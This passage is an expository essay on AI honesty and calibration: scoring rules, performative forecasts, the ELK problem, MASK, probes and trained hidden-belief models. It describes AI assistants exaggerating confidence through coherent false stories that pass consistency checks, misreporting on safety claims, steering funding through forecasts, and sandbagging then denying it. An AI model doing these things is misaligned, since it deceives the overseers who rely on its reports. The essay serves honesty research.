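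Training can make a model's choices more Bayesian. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) studied versions of Gemma 2 that recommend flights and learn a user's preferences over five rounds. One version was trained on the user's true choices, and another on an ideal Bayesian assistant's recommendations, which were sometimes wrong. The second agreed with the ideal assistant 84% of the time, and the first 69%.

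They also estimated each version's beliefs from its internal activity. The version trained on true choices held more information about the user's preferences than it used in its recommendations. A model's output can therefore leave out information the model represents internally, without any intention to deceive.

### What incoherence proves

Incoherent reports, such as 60% for each of two rival explanations, can't all match one coherent set of beliefs. The conflict doesn't show which report, if either, misstates what the assistant believes. The assistant might believe 60% and 40% and exaggerate the second, or believe 40% and 60% and exaggerate the first. It might also honestly report 60% both times because its beliefs conflict, or because it formed a new opinion in each conversation.

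A tester can partly separate these cases by repeating the questions. If the assistant's answers to one question range from 45% to 75%, random variation may explain the conflict. Fluri and colleagues found that such variation accounted for less than 20% of the strong paraphrase violations in their study. If both reports stay at 60%, the conflict is stable, but it could still be a lie or a mistake.

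A pattern of conflicts can be more informative than a single one. Suppose the assistant gives one of two incompatible explanations 80% when a user favours it, and gives the other 75% when a different user favours that one. If the assistant consistently gives an explanation a higher probability when the user favours it, and the users' opinions contain no evidence, it is probably flattering them.

### A false story can be coherent

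Andrews and Sarkar note that a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent. A dishonest assistant can be coherent too. Suppose it believes with 70% confidence that a model recognises safety tests, but wants to report 90%. It also considers a planned experiment 80% likely to succeed if the model recognises tests and 30% likely otherwise. The assistant can stay coherent by reporting a 75% chance of success, which follows from the false 90%, instead of the 65% that follows from its actual belief.

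| Probability | Honest report | False story |
|---|---|---|
| The model recognises tests | 70% | 90% |
| The model doesn't recognise tests | 30% | 10% |
| The experiment succeeds | 65% | 75% |
| The model recognises tests and the experiment succeeds | 56% | 72% |
| The model recognises tests, given success | 86% | 96% |
| The model recognises tests, given failure | 40% | 72% |

The false story passes every check. The probabilities of the two opposite claims add up to 100%. The conditional rule gives 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and the expected evidence rule gives 0.96 × 0.75 + 0.72 × 0.25 = 0.90. The checks test whether a coherent set of beliefs could produce the reports, and the false beliefs are coherent.

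Fluri and colleagues suggest that consistency checks could help detect lies, assuming that consistent answers are easier to give when they are true. That is plausible for an assistant that invents each answer separately, especially when it answers in separate conversations and can't predict the next question. Ten yes-or-no claims have 1,024 possible combinations of answers, and the assistant's probabilities for all of them must add up to 100%. But an assistant that changes a single belief and reasons normally from there doesn't need to remember its earlier answers to stay consistent, as long as it starts from the same false probability each time.

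Such a story is harder to maintain when it must fit facts the tester already knows. The tester could train some models to recognise tests and others not to, and run the experiment on both kinds. Suppose the experiment succeeds on 80% of the first kind and 30% of the second. If the trained models resemble the one in question, the assistant can't change those two figures without contradicting the data. To keep its claim at 90%, it must then give the experiment a 75% chance of succeeding on that model, even though it believes the chance is 65%.

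That prediction can be scored, but the expected penalty for the exaggeration is only 0.1², or 0.01, under the Brier rule. If the assistant's own beliefs were well calibrated and it exaggerated in the same way about many separate claims, the tester would need about 90 independent results before the ten-point gap between 75% and 65% reached two standard errors.

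## Predictions that change which research succeeds

The proof that a proper scoring rule rewards honesty assumes that the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. This assumption fails when people act on the forecast. If a laboratory funds the projects that an assistant rates highly, the assistant's ratings affect which projects succeed.

Performative predictions can be self-fulfilling or self-defeating. Khosrowi gives an example of each in *Automating Pursuitworthiness*. An economic model predicts that a bank will run short of cash, so customers withdraw their money and the bank does run short. An epidemic model predicts many deaths, so people avoid contact and fewer die. Sometimes the purpose of a prediction is to change the outcome. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) notes that people predict an illness partly to prevent it. People may also try to game a prediction. In an example from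 *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), customers change their finances to look safer to a credit risk model, until the model stops working.

### One project with two accurate forecasts

Suppose a laboratory gives a project resources if the assistant rates its chance of success at 50% or more. The project succeeds 80% of the time with the resources and 10% of the time without them. Forecasts of 80% and 10% are both fixed points, because each leads the laboratory to make the decision that makes the forecast accurate.

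If the assistant states p and the resulting chance of success is q, its expected Brier score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). In the original proof, the second term didn't depend on the report, but here it does. The 80% forecast has an expected score of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and the 10% forecast has an expected score of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. An assistant that minimizes its expected score will therefore state 10%, and the project will get nothing. The logarithmic score also favours 10%.

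The assistant states the 10% it believes, so it isn't lying. It prefers this forecast only because failure without resources is easier to predict than success with them. If the resources raised the chance of success to 95%, an accurate forecast would score 0.05, and the assistant would prefer the forecast that gets the project funded. Over 100 such projects, stating 10% each time leads to about 10 successes, and stating 80% leads to about 80. Both sets of forecasts are calibrated, but the 10% forecasts get the better Brier score and lead to about 70 fewer successful projects.

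*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) describes a newspaper's AI system that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all fixed points, meaning that if the newspaper publishes one of them, the probability of a run equals the forecast. The expected Brier score is 0.09 at both 10% and 90%, so it gives the system no reason to prefer the 10% forecast, which makes a run less likely.

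### When no forecast is accurate

A self-defeating prediction may have no fixed point, meaning no estimate that stays accurate once people act on it. Suppose a project has a 90% risk of failure, and the laboratory sends help only if the assistant puts the risk above 70%. The help cuts the risk to 10%. Any estimate above 70% is then too high, and any other estimate is too low.

| Stated risk of failure | Laboratory's response | Actual risk | Expected Brier score |
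|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | No help | 90% | 0.73 |
| 70% | No help | 90% | 0.13 |
| 71% | Help | 10% | 0.46 |
| 90% | Help | 10% | 0.73 |

Any forecast of 70% or less is too low, and any higher forecast is too high. The assistant gets its best expected score by stating exactly 70%, the highest forecast that doesn't prompt anyone to help. If it states 90%, the risk before anyone acts, it will probably save the project but get one of the worst scores in the table.

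The sudden jump at 70% rules out an accurate forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues note that a fixed point always exists if the actual probability changes continuously with the forecast. Suppose the laboratory sends more help as the forecast rises, so that the risk falls steadily from 90% at a forecast of 60% to 10% at a forecast of 80%. A forecast of 66% is then accurate.

### How far the best-scoring report can be from the truth

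In the funding example, the best-scoring forecast is at least accurate, because a small change in the forecast affects funding only at 50%. When resources rise gradually with the forecast, the best-scoring report usually isn't accurate. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that for every strictly proper scoring rule, there are cases with exactly one accurate report, or fixed point, in which some other report scores better. They also showed that if the relationship between forecast and outcome is a random smooth function, then under mild conditions the probability that the best-scoring report is a fixed point is zero, leaving aside reports that give some outcome a 0% chance.

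Suppose a project has a 70% chance of success if the assistant forecasts 70%, and each percentage point added to the forecast attracts enough support to raise the actual chance by a quarter of a point. Only the 70% forecast is accurate, and its expected Brier score is 0.21. If the assistant forecasts 80%, the actual chance rises to 72.5% and the expected score improves to 0.205, because the more predictable outcome lowers the score by more than the exaggeration raises it.

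Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, derived a formula for cases like this one that confirms 80% is the best report. If the accurate forecast were 30%, the best report would be 20%. The assistant therefore reports a probability too far from 50% when the outcome follows the forecast. The pattern reverses when extreme forecasts make the outcome less certain, as when supporters of a sure winner don't vote.

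Oesterheld and colleagues give an upper limit on the error of the best report. Under the Brier score, this limit is the forecast's influence multiplied by the report's distance from 50%. In this example, the influence is 0.25 and the distance is 30 points, so the limit is 7.5 points, exactly the gap between 80% and 72.5%. They also simulated 948 random cases with five possible outcomes. The average distance (the square root of the summed squared errors) between the best report and the resulting probabilities was 0.10.

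For yes-or-no questions, other proper scoring rules can make the error as small as the designer likes if the forecast's influence has a known limit. Such rules penalize misreports much more at some probabilities than at others. To cut the error in the example from 7.5 points to one, Oesterheld and colleagues' exponential rule must penalize a small misreport about 65 times as heavily near 67% as near 50%. They proved that any rule that keeps the error this small has a similar imbalance, which grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. An AI model trained with such a rule might become much worse at judging probabilities near 50%.

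With three or more outcomes, for example if a project can succeed, fail or prove inconclusive, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every relationship between prediction and outcome in which the prediction has a given level of influence. Even with two outcomes, an assistant scored by a rule that makes its reports accurate still prefers some fixed points to others. The exponential rule would favour 80% in the funding example, which is what the laboratory wants, but for the same reason it would favour a 90% risk of a bank run over a 10% risk.

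### Whether an assistant would learn to steer

These results are about an assistant that considers its own influence when it chooses a forecast. Training on past outcomes doesn't directly reward this, because those outcomes are already fixed.

Oesterheld and colleagues discuss training methods in which the developer repeatedly adjusts the forecast to match the outcomes of the previous one. Under suitable conditions, the forecasts reach a fixed point, and the process doesn't favour the most predictable one. In the gradual example, a first forecast of 50% produces a 65% success rate, the next forecast of 65% produces about 69%, and later forecasts settle at 70%. In the self-defeating example, the forecasts alternate between 90% and 10% forever.

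The method can still settle on a bad fixed point. If the first forecast in the funding example is 40%, the project gets no resources, and projects without resources succeed 10% of the time. The next forecast is 10%, and later forecasts stay there. The assistant never learns what the resources would have achieved, even though nothing rewarded it for withholding them.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists several ways an AI system might come to use its influence over outcomes. It might search through possible forecasts and pick the one with the best expected score, or it might start doing so only after deployment, when it can affect outcomes. Developers could also accidentally select for forecasts that steer outcomes. Suppose a laboratory tests two versions of an assistant on live projects, and one tends to say 80% while the other tends to say 10%. If the laboratory keeps the version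 with the better Brier score, it keeps the one whose low forecasts deprive projects of resources, though neither version was trying to influence anything.

### Forecasting each decision separately

The assistant can avoid the conflict between accuracy and influence by giving one forecast for each possible decision. In the self-defeating example, it would say that the risk of failure is 90% without help and 10% with it. Both numbers stay correct whatever the laboratory does. Climate scientists similarly forecast temperatures under several scenarios for future pollution.

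Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, showed that this requires the forecast to affect the outcome only through the decisions it lists. If we know only which factors influence which, this condition is necessary and sufficient to guarantee that a correct forecast exists. The condition fails if a high forecast also helps a project recruit better scientists, because the project's chance of success with funding then still depends on the forecast.

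A second problem is that the laboratory learns the outcome only of the project it funds. Suppose project A would succeed 50% of the time and project B 25% of the time, and the laboratory will fund whichever has the higher forecast. If the assistant reports honestly, the laboratory funds A and the assistant's expected Brier score is 0.25. If it gives A only 20%, the laboratory funds B and the expected score improves to 0.19. The false forecast for A doesn't hurt the assistant's score because nobody carries out A. The earlier hiring example had the same flaw, but the expert in that case wanted credit for improving a forecast, while the assistant prefers the more predictable project.

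Boeken and colleagues proved that ordinary proper scoring rules can't solve this problem in general. If the decision-maker responds to accurate forecasts by choosing whichever project is hardest to predict, a false forecast can improve the score, even when it is for the chosen project.

One proposed solution removes the reward for predictability. The tester squares the difference between the forecast and the success rate s among n comparable projects, then subtracts s(1 − s)/(n − 1). On average, the result equals the squared difference between the forecast and the true probability of success. Accurate forecasts of 80% and 10% then both have an expected penalty of zero, so the assistant no longer improves its score by withholding funding from projects, though it doesn't improve it by funding them either. The method needs at least two comparable outcomes for each decision, so it can't score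 a forecast about a single theory.

Boeken and colleagues also consider rewarding the assistant mainly for how well the chosen project turns out, with a smaller reward for accuracy. Suppose the assistant gets one point if the funded project succeeds, plus 0.2 × (1 − its Brier score). Reporting honestly earns 0.65 on average, and steering the laboratory towards B earns 0.41. The laboratory has to know the smallest difference in value between its options, because too large an accuracy reward could make steering worthwhile again. It also has to put a value on every outcome in advance, which is hard when it might learn more from a failed project than from a successful one.

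### Choosing some projects at random

As in the hiring example, the laboratory can remove the incentive to steer its choice by drawing projects at random and dividing each score by the project's chance of being drawn. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) shows why this works. If the laboratory funds a project with probability c, the project contributes c × (score / c) to the assistant's expected total. The c cancels out, so the assistant expects the same total as if the laboratory carried out every project. In the example, the total expected Brier score is 0.44 for the honest forecasts and 0.53 for the false ones, whatever each project's chance of being funded.

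Forecasters don't need to know the odds in advance if they trust that every project has a chance of being funded, but the laboratory does. It must also sometimes fund a project that it expects to do worse. As before, scores can become very large when an unlikely project is chosen. If B had a 1% chance of being funded, was funded and then succeeded, a 25% forecast of success would get a Brier score of 56.

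Hudson adds that a decision-maker often can't commit to choosing a sufficiently bad option, even with a tiny probability. A responsible laboratory, for example, wouldn't run a dangerous experiment just to give its forecasters a reason to report honestly. If the probabilities were very small, training would also need an enormous amount of data before the rare choices occurred often enough to matter.

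### Setting forecasters against each other

Hudson proposes scoring each assistant by how much better it forecasts the chosen project than its rivals do. If one assistant steers the laboratory towards an easier question, its rivals benefit equally, so it gains no advantage.

Suppose two assistants forecast whether projects A and B will succeed, and the laboratory judges each project by the more favourable of the two forecasts. If both assistants give A a 20% chance when they believe it has a 50% chance, the laboratory funds B and the assistants score equally. Either one can do better by reporting 50%, because the laboratory will then fund A and the honest assistant will outscore the other by an expected 0.09. If both exaggerate B's chances so that the laboratory funds it, either one can again outscore the other by reporting B's chances honestly, which won't change the decision.

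Hudson proved that at least one equilibrium exists, and that in every equilibrium the decision-maker picks the best option and all forecasters report honestly on it. Among scoring rules that treat all outcomes, options and forecasters alike, only this kind of competition guarantees this. Forecasts for unchosen options may still be false, because forecasters don't score strictly better by being honest about them. The decision-maker can fix this by choosing at random, and when forecasters compete, it needs to randomise only among options it is willing to choose.

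Hudson compared ordinary and competitive scoring on small neural networks in an artificial setting with eight possible actions and eight outcomes. The networks could learn to steer the decision-maker's choice. With ordinary scoring, their forecasts became more accurate for the chosen actions but less accurate across all actions, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. With competitive scoring, both kinds of accuracy and the decision-maker's results improved. Competitive scoring also reduced steering in networks that had already learned it.

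The proofs assume that all the forecasters have the same information. Suppose one assistant knows that the true chances of success are 50% for A and 25% for B, while its rival forecasts 50% for everything, which always gives the rival a Brier score of 0.25. The laboratory averages their forecasts and funds the project with the higher average. If the informed assistant is honest, the laboratory funds A and the two assistants tie. If it instead forecasts 20% for A, the averages are 35% for A and 37.5% for B, so the laboratory funds B, where the informed assistant's extra knowledge lets it beat its rival by about 0.06 on average.

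Two copies of one model have the same knowledge, but if they always give the same answers, they always tie, even when the answers are false. The competition gives them a reason to answer honestly only if each copy treats the other's answer as fixed and tries to beat it.

### Forecasting a pilot study or sealing the forecast

*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2023) suggests scoring forecasts against something the decision can't affect. The laboratory could run a small pilot study, keep the result secret and ask the assistant to predict it. It could then fund the best project without any random choice, because the pilot's result is the same whichever project the laboratory funds.

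The assistant's best report is the probability that the pilot will be positive, not the probability that the project will succeed, as with a replication that sometimes gives the wrong result. If the pilot is right two thirds of the time, an assistant that believes a project has a 70% chance of success should report 57%. A laboratory that knows the pilot's error rate can convert this back into 70%.

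The pilot must be related to the project's success, and its errors must be independent of the assistant's. Anyone who knows the result must keep it from the assistant. Wang and Pfeiffer tested their method only in simulations, where the forecasters performed about as well as a calculation that used all their information. A real pilot may favour projects that show quick results, which would reward the assistant for predicting that bias.

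The simplest solution is to seal the forecast until the outcome is known. A sealed forecast can't influence anyone, so an ordinary proper scoring rule works again, but the laboratory can't use the forecast to decide what to fund. According to Boeken and colleagues, some Covid forecasters got a weaker form of this protection by forecasting only a short time ahead, before new health measures would have much effect.

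### Evidence that predictions steer science

*Social Influence and the Allocation of Scientific Attention in AI Populations* (Chupilkin, 2026) tested how signals direct the attention of AI agents. The experiment gave 1,000 agents running GPT-5.6 Sol the titles and abstracts of 114 economics papers and asked which ones they would read in full. Half the agents also saw how often earlier agents in their group had chosen each paper. These agents chose 14.3 papers on average, compared with 17.3 for the others, and together they covered 73 papers instead of 90.

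In a second experiment, Chupilkin gave randomly chosen papers five invented selections before any agent had made a choice. The agents then chose these papers 60% of the time, compared with 14% when the same papers started with none. The effect was slightly larger for the last five agents in each group of ten than for the first five. This is strong evidence that an arbitrary signal can change which papers this model chooses. But the signal was a popularity count rather than a forecast, and the agents were choosing what to read rather than what to fund or investigate. The papers had also been picked for their moderate appeal, and a signal might matter less for a paper that almost every agent would choose anyway.

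Early attention affects which research succeeds only if it leads to further advantages. *Science Utopia* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looked for such advantages in simulated research communities where language models played researchers, reviewers and funders. It compared applicants who narrowly won an early grant with those who narrowly missed one. Over the next three years, the winners received 1.5 units less funding on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 14.5 less to 11.5 more. The simulation provides no evidence that early success leads to more funding later, but the interval is too wide to rule it out.

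Funding still became much more unequal in larger simulations that ran for ten years. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 when one person has everything, rose from about 0.04 to 0.36. About half the researchers ran out of resources and left, but the range of research topics stayed broad.

In the simulation, researchers submitted existing papers from a database rather than doing new research. Funding could keep a researcher active, but it couldn't make a given study better. Jin and colleagues therefore could not test the effect that the funding example depends on, which is that a project succeeds because it received resources.

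Khosrowi considers AI systems that predict discoveries or suggest what to study next. Some developers test these systems on past research, for example by asking which pairs of concepts later papers would connect. The predictions couldn't have influenced those papers, so good results are evidence that the system has learned something about how research develops. Once scientists read the predictions, a system may be accurate either because it predicted what they would have done anyway or because they followed its predictions. They might also avoid a predicted topic to escape competition, which would make the prediction self-defeating.

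Khosrowi's argument is conceptual, and he calls the effect of these systems on the direction of research an open empirical question. Chupilkin measured an effect of signals on AI readers, and Jin and colleagues studied careers in an artificial world. Neither measured whether an AI forecast changed which real projects succeeded. Forecasts plausibly have this effect where funders rely on them, but its size is unknown.

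### Why an accurate forecaster may not be impartial

If forecasts do decide funding, a biased assistant can build an excellent record. Suppose 100 projects are equally promising, and each follows the rule in the funding example. Half come from a famous university and half from an unknown one. The assistant gives every project from the famous university an 80% chance of success and every other project a 10% chance. The laboratory funds the first group, where 40 projects succeed, and turns down the second, where 5 succeed.

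The projects did not differ until the assistant's forecasts made some more likely to succeed than others. The assistant is perfectly calibrated on these projects and appears to discriminate well between good and bad ones, with an AUROC of 0.85 and a Brier score of 0.125, compared with a Brier score of 0.248 for stating the overall success rate every time.

The reports are even honest, since the assistant correctly believes that the projects it rates at 10% will usually fail, so asking whether its confidence matches its beliefs would not reveal the bias. Asking how likely each project is to succeed if funded would help. An impartial assistant would say 80% for all of them, but a biased one could give a lower number for the projects from the unknown university, and nobody would discover the error if the laboratory never funded any of them.

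The laboratory can test whether the forecasts come true only because people act on them by sealing the forecasts for a random set of projects and choosing by lottery which of them to fund. If so, the funded projects in this set that were rated at 10% would succeed as often as those rated at 80%. If the assistant had recognised real differences in quality, the projects it rated highly would still do better. This test requires the laboratory to spend some of its budget against the assistant's advice.

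## Why a good score does not establish honesty

All the scores described so far compare an assistant's reports with something outside the assistant, such as an outcome, a panel's verdict, another forecast or the laws of probability. An assistant is honest when its reports match its beliefs, and none of these scores compares the two.

Suppose 70 out of 100 claims are true, and each of four assistants reports a single probability that it uses for every claim. A report is accurate if it is 70%.

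| Belief | Report | Honest? | Accurate? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | Yes | Yes | 0.21 |
| 90% | 70% | No | Yes | 0.21 |
| 90% | 90% | Yes | No | 0.25 |
| 70% | 90% | No | No | 0.25 |

The score measures how accurate the reports are. Because it depends only on the reports and the outcomes, an honest report of 70% gets the same score as a dishonest one when the outcome is the same.

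### A few false reports among a thousand

An assistant is more likely to misreport on a few sensitive subjects than on everything. Suppose its beliefs are calibrated and it reports them honestly on 980 of 1,000 questions. On each of the other 20, it believes the probability is 50% but reports 90%. Each false report worsens the expected Brier score on that question by 0.4² = 0.16, so the average over all 1,000 questions worsens by only 20 × 0.16 / 1,000 = 0.0032.

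Chance variation would hide a change of that size. If the assistant's actual confidence is 70% on each of the 980 questions where it reports honestly, and the outcomes are independent, chance typically moves the average score by about 0.006. The tester also doesn't know what the average would have been if all the reports had been honest.

Looking only at the 90% reports helps a little. If the assistant also gave 180 honest reports of 90%, about 172 of the 200 claims would be true, or 86%. That is slightly less than two standard deviations below the 90% expected from honest reporting. The 20 false reports would be easy to spot if scored separately, because about 10 of the claims would be true instead of 18, but the tester would have to guess which subject to examine. Claims about the safety of the developer's own models would be a sensible place to start.

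If the 20 questions never resolve, they never enter the average, so the score is the same as if the assistant had been honest, however many other questions the tester adds. They could easily be left out, since question writers select questions that will resolve. The assistant could exaggerate on such questions without planning to deceive anyone, because training that penalises exaggeration wherever an answer exists may leave it in place elsewhere.

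### Reporting what evaluators will accept

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains how training could produce such an assistant. It describes an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what the camera will show after each possible series of actions, and people choose the actions whose predicted footage looks best. But some actions would tamper with the camera so that it showed a diamond that was no longer there. To predict that footage, the system must somehow represent the tampering, even though people can't see it.

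The developers therefore train the system to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the vault. They can reward correct answers only in simple cases, where people know what happened. Two ways of answering do equally well in these cases. A "direct translator" puts what the system represents into human terms. A "human simulator" predicts what a person would conclude from the video and gives that as the answer. The two differ only when the person would be wrong, which is when the developers most need the answer. If people sometimes make mistakes in the training cases too, the simulator gets more reward because it reproduces those mistakes.

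An assistant that states the probability it expects a panel to accept, instead of its own, is a human simulator in this sense.

Friedl and colleagues proved that if the evaluator's errors during training follow a pattern the system can learn, every system that performs optimally in training and under any change of conditions is a simulator. With perfect feedback, they proved only that training may produce a simulator. This second result gives no probability, and it covers training that doesn't distinguish between equally capable systems. It might not apply if a developer could reward the right internal process rather than the right answers.

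The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes one attempt to favour the translator. A simulator gives the same answer whenever the camera shows the same picture, while a translator's answer depends on what really happened, so developers could reward answers that vary more when the picture is the same. However, a system could vary its answers without revealing what it knew, by using its internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations a person would consider possible and then describing that situation.

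### Benchmarks that separate lying from error

If outside scores can't reveal what a model believes, the simplest alternative is to question it when it has no obvious reason to lie. In MASK, Ren and colleagues wrote 1,500 examples, each with a checkable fact and a prompt that pressures the model to misstate it. They also asked about each fact neutrally three times, and added two related questions for yes-or-no facts. If the neutral answers conflicted, they recorded that the model had no belief and didn't count its answer under pressure as a lie.

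Among ten leading models of early 2025, the share of examples with a lie ranged from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. Newer models have since replaced all ten, so these figures are weak evidence about current assistants. The method performed fairly well when Ren and colleagues checked it. Hand labels for 150 examples matched the automatic labels 86% of the time. When they removed the pressure and asked GPT-4o whether its earlier statement was true, its answers agreed with their labels 84% of the time.

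The main objection is that even a neutral answer may not reflect what the assistant believes. An assistant that exaggerates even without pressure would give matching answers in both settings and count as honest. MASK also leaves out questions whose answers are widely debated, and it compares facts rather than probabilities. A tester could adapt it by asking for the chance that an explanation is right, first neutrally and then on behalf of a user who hopes to publish it. A rise from 70% to 90% would show that pressure changed the stated probability, but not that the assistant believed the original 70%.

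### Comparing stated confidence with behaviour

A tester can also compare the assistant's stated confidence with its behavior, such as how often it repeats an answer. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) asked an eight-billion-parameter model 296 forecasting questions, ten times at each of several randomness settings. As they raised the randomness, the share of attempts that gave the most common answer fell from 66% to 30%, while the model's stated confidence stayed near 50%.

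The model's accuracy stayed at about 37% as its repeated answers disagreed more, so the extra disagreement came from the sampling setting, not from weaker knowledge. Agreement between repeated answers therefore measures randomness in how a model writes as well as uncertainty about the world. The model's stated confidence was too high throughout, but it had no reason to fall as disagreement grew.

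An assistant's choices may be better evidence of what it believes than its stated confidence, because it should act on its beliefs. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, asked models for the probability that a patient had a condition and, in a separate conversation, for a decision about the same patient. If the stated probability includes all the model's information about the condition, also knowing the decision should not help predict who is ill. Suppose a model gives 200 patients a 30% chance of having a disease and orders a test for half of them. If 40 of the 100 it chose to test have the disease, and 20 of the other 100 do, its choices contained information missing from the 30% estimate.

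Models' reports on four kinds of medical task showed such gaps, but the gaps were small for the strongest models. The comparison doesn't require any assumption about what the model values. It is well suited to detecting selective exaggeration, because an assistant that mixes false reports of 90% with honest ones will probably treat the two groups of claims differently.

An assistant can pass this test dishonestly. If it always says 80% when it believes 60%, and 90% when it believes 80%, each report still corresponds to a single belief, so its choices add no information beyond its reports. Yamin and colleagues note that an agent that gives random probabilities and makes random choices would pass too. The test also requires knowing who was ill, so it can't be used on an open research claim.

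Bets at fixed odds can reveal that an assistant uniformly exaggerates its confidence, even when the correct answers are unknown. A bet that wins $1 if an explanation is right and loses $4 if it is wrong is worth taking only above 80% confidence. If an assistant reports 90% confidence but declines the bet, its report and its choice are inconsistent, unless it is risk-averse. By varying the odds, the tester can find the break-even probability at which the assistant switches between accepting and declining.

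In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) used bets like these to test whether a single belief lies behind a model's answers. They took 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the hidden enemy in the party game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case they used 16 prompts, some asking for a probability and others for a decision. They then inferred one number per case from some of the responses and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions put 80% to 95% of pairs of responses in the right order. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models. Stated probabilities measured the inferred number fairly well, especially for the most capable models.

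These bets are the best behavioural evidence that strong models have something like a degree of belief and usually report it. But the models had nothing at stake, and an assistant that falsely reported 90% confidence and consistently acted on it would look the same as one that was 90% confident, much as a coherent false story can look true.

An assistant's stated confidence and its choices might also agree because both reflect something other than a belief about the truth. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) found that stated confidence was a much better predictor of whether a model would later stand by its answer or abstain than of whether the answer was right. This held for four ordinary models and four reasoning models. In Gemma 4, changing an internal signal specific to stated confidence also changed how often the model abstained. A stated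 90% may therefore reflect the assistant's readiness to commit to an explanation rather than a belief that the explanation is 90% likely.

### Reading confidence from internal activity

Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can look for a belief without relying on what the model says or does. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, altered and blocked parts of this activity to trace where stated confidence comes from. They found that a model evaluates its answer while producing it, stores the result just after the answer and retrieves it when asked for a number. The number therefore comes from an earlier evaluation and is not made up on request, although that evaluation might still be the readiness to commit that Kumaran described rather than a belief.

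The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's internal activity. Sarfati and colleagues trained one to predict whether their forecasting model's answers would be correct. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 4.4 percentage points for the probe and 9.3 for the model's stated confidence. When the model's stated confidence was 93%, its answers were correct only 70% of the time.

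The probe's better number does not establish that the model had a more accurate estimate than the one it stated. The probe was trained on thousands of answers marked right or wrong, and could have learned from them that the model is overconfident. It separated right answers from wrong ones no better than stated confidence did (both had an AUROC of about 0.76), so it may have done little more than correct for that overconfidence.

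The evidence is stronger for another model, GLM-4.5-Air. A probe of its internal activity predicted its accuracy with an AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.69 for its stated confidence. The probe still did better after Sarfati and colleagues removed cases in which the reasoning had already given a probability. The model's internal activity therefore contained information about its accuracy that its stated confidence left out, but as with the models that recommended flights, that doesn't establish dishonesty.

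Probes also have to be trained on settled questions. The average gap for the forecasting model's probe rose to 14 percentage points on questions from a different news source, and open research claims may differ even more from the training questions.

Other probes are meant to detect lying itself. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight of them on models playing characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist. Many failed, and many responded strongly to whether the model was following instructions or to how likely its wording was. Both usually correlate with truth in the probes' training examples but need not elsewhere.

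A reliable probe may not be possible for every model. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that a probe needs some internal process that is consistently active when the model lies. In its hypothetical example, a model that is just an enormous table of stored responses could produce the same false statements, but it would look up a lie by the same process as any other response.

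### Test models with a known belief

To test these methods, researchers need a model whose belief they already know. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained 13 models to act on a hidden belief and deny it. One learned to believe that the user was a woman. It used feminine grammar when translating the user's words into French but, when asked, said it had no information about the user's gender. Another deliberately did badly on maths questions in English and denied it.

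The beliefs appeared in the models' written reasoning and, for some of the models, affected tasks unlike those in training. The models with a belief about gender acted on it in 60% of new cases in one version and 78% in a newer one.

Existing detectors mostly failed on these models. Two probes and a method based on unrelated follow-up questions typically had a balanced accuracy between 81% and 85% when models lied because a prompt told them to, but between 50% and 65% on the trained models. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies detected and the share of honest answers recognised, so guessing gives 50%. Another language model that read the written reasoning scored 82%, but it had an advantage because Cooney and colleagues had removed the trained models' responses whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief.

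They acknowledge a circularity in their test. Researchers can confirm that a model holds a hidden belief only by detecting it, so the test includes only beliefs that some method can already detect. Without that confirmation, a model trained to make a false statement may not be lying, because it might have come to believe the statement or merely learned to repeat it. Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven groups of earlier test models and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. They conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes, though they may still be useful as one part of an audit.

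Researchers can also implant a false belief and test how deeply the model holds it. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 invented documents for each false fact, for example that cakes usually bake at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. The model then used the false temperature in related tasks and often defended the implanted facts in a debate. In a smaller model, a probe could still distinguish most implanted falsehoods from true statements, but not the most plausible ones. This doesn't prove that the model disbelieved the falsehoods the probe detected, because the invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages, and the probe may have picked up traces of that difference.

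*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports a related problem with inferring belief from behaviour. When the false fact was about the model's own situation, its actions couldn't show whether it believed the fact or was going along with what it had been told. The paper therefore claims only that behaviour changed.

These studies implanted facts, whereas a confidence report expresses a degree of belief. To test the methods on degrees of belief, researchers could train a model on records of many similar explanations, of which 70% held up, and then reward it for telling users that new ones are 90% likely to hold up. If the model's bets and internal activity still indicated 70%, the methods would have detected the exaggeration. If they indicated 90%, the methods might have failed, or the rewards might have changed what the model believed.

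### Whether there is one belief to report

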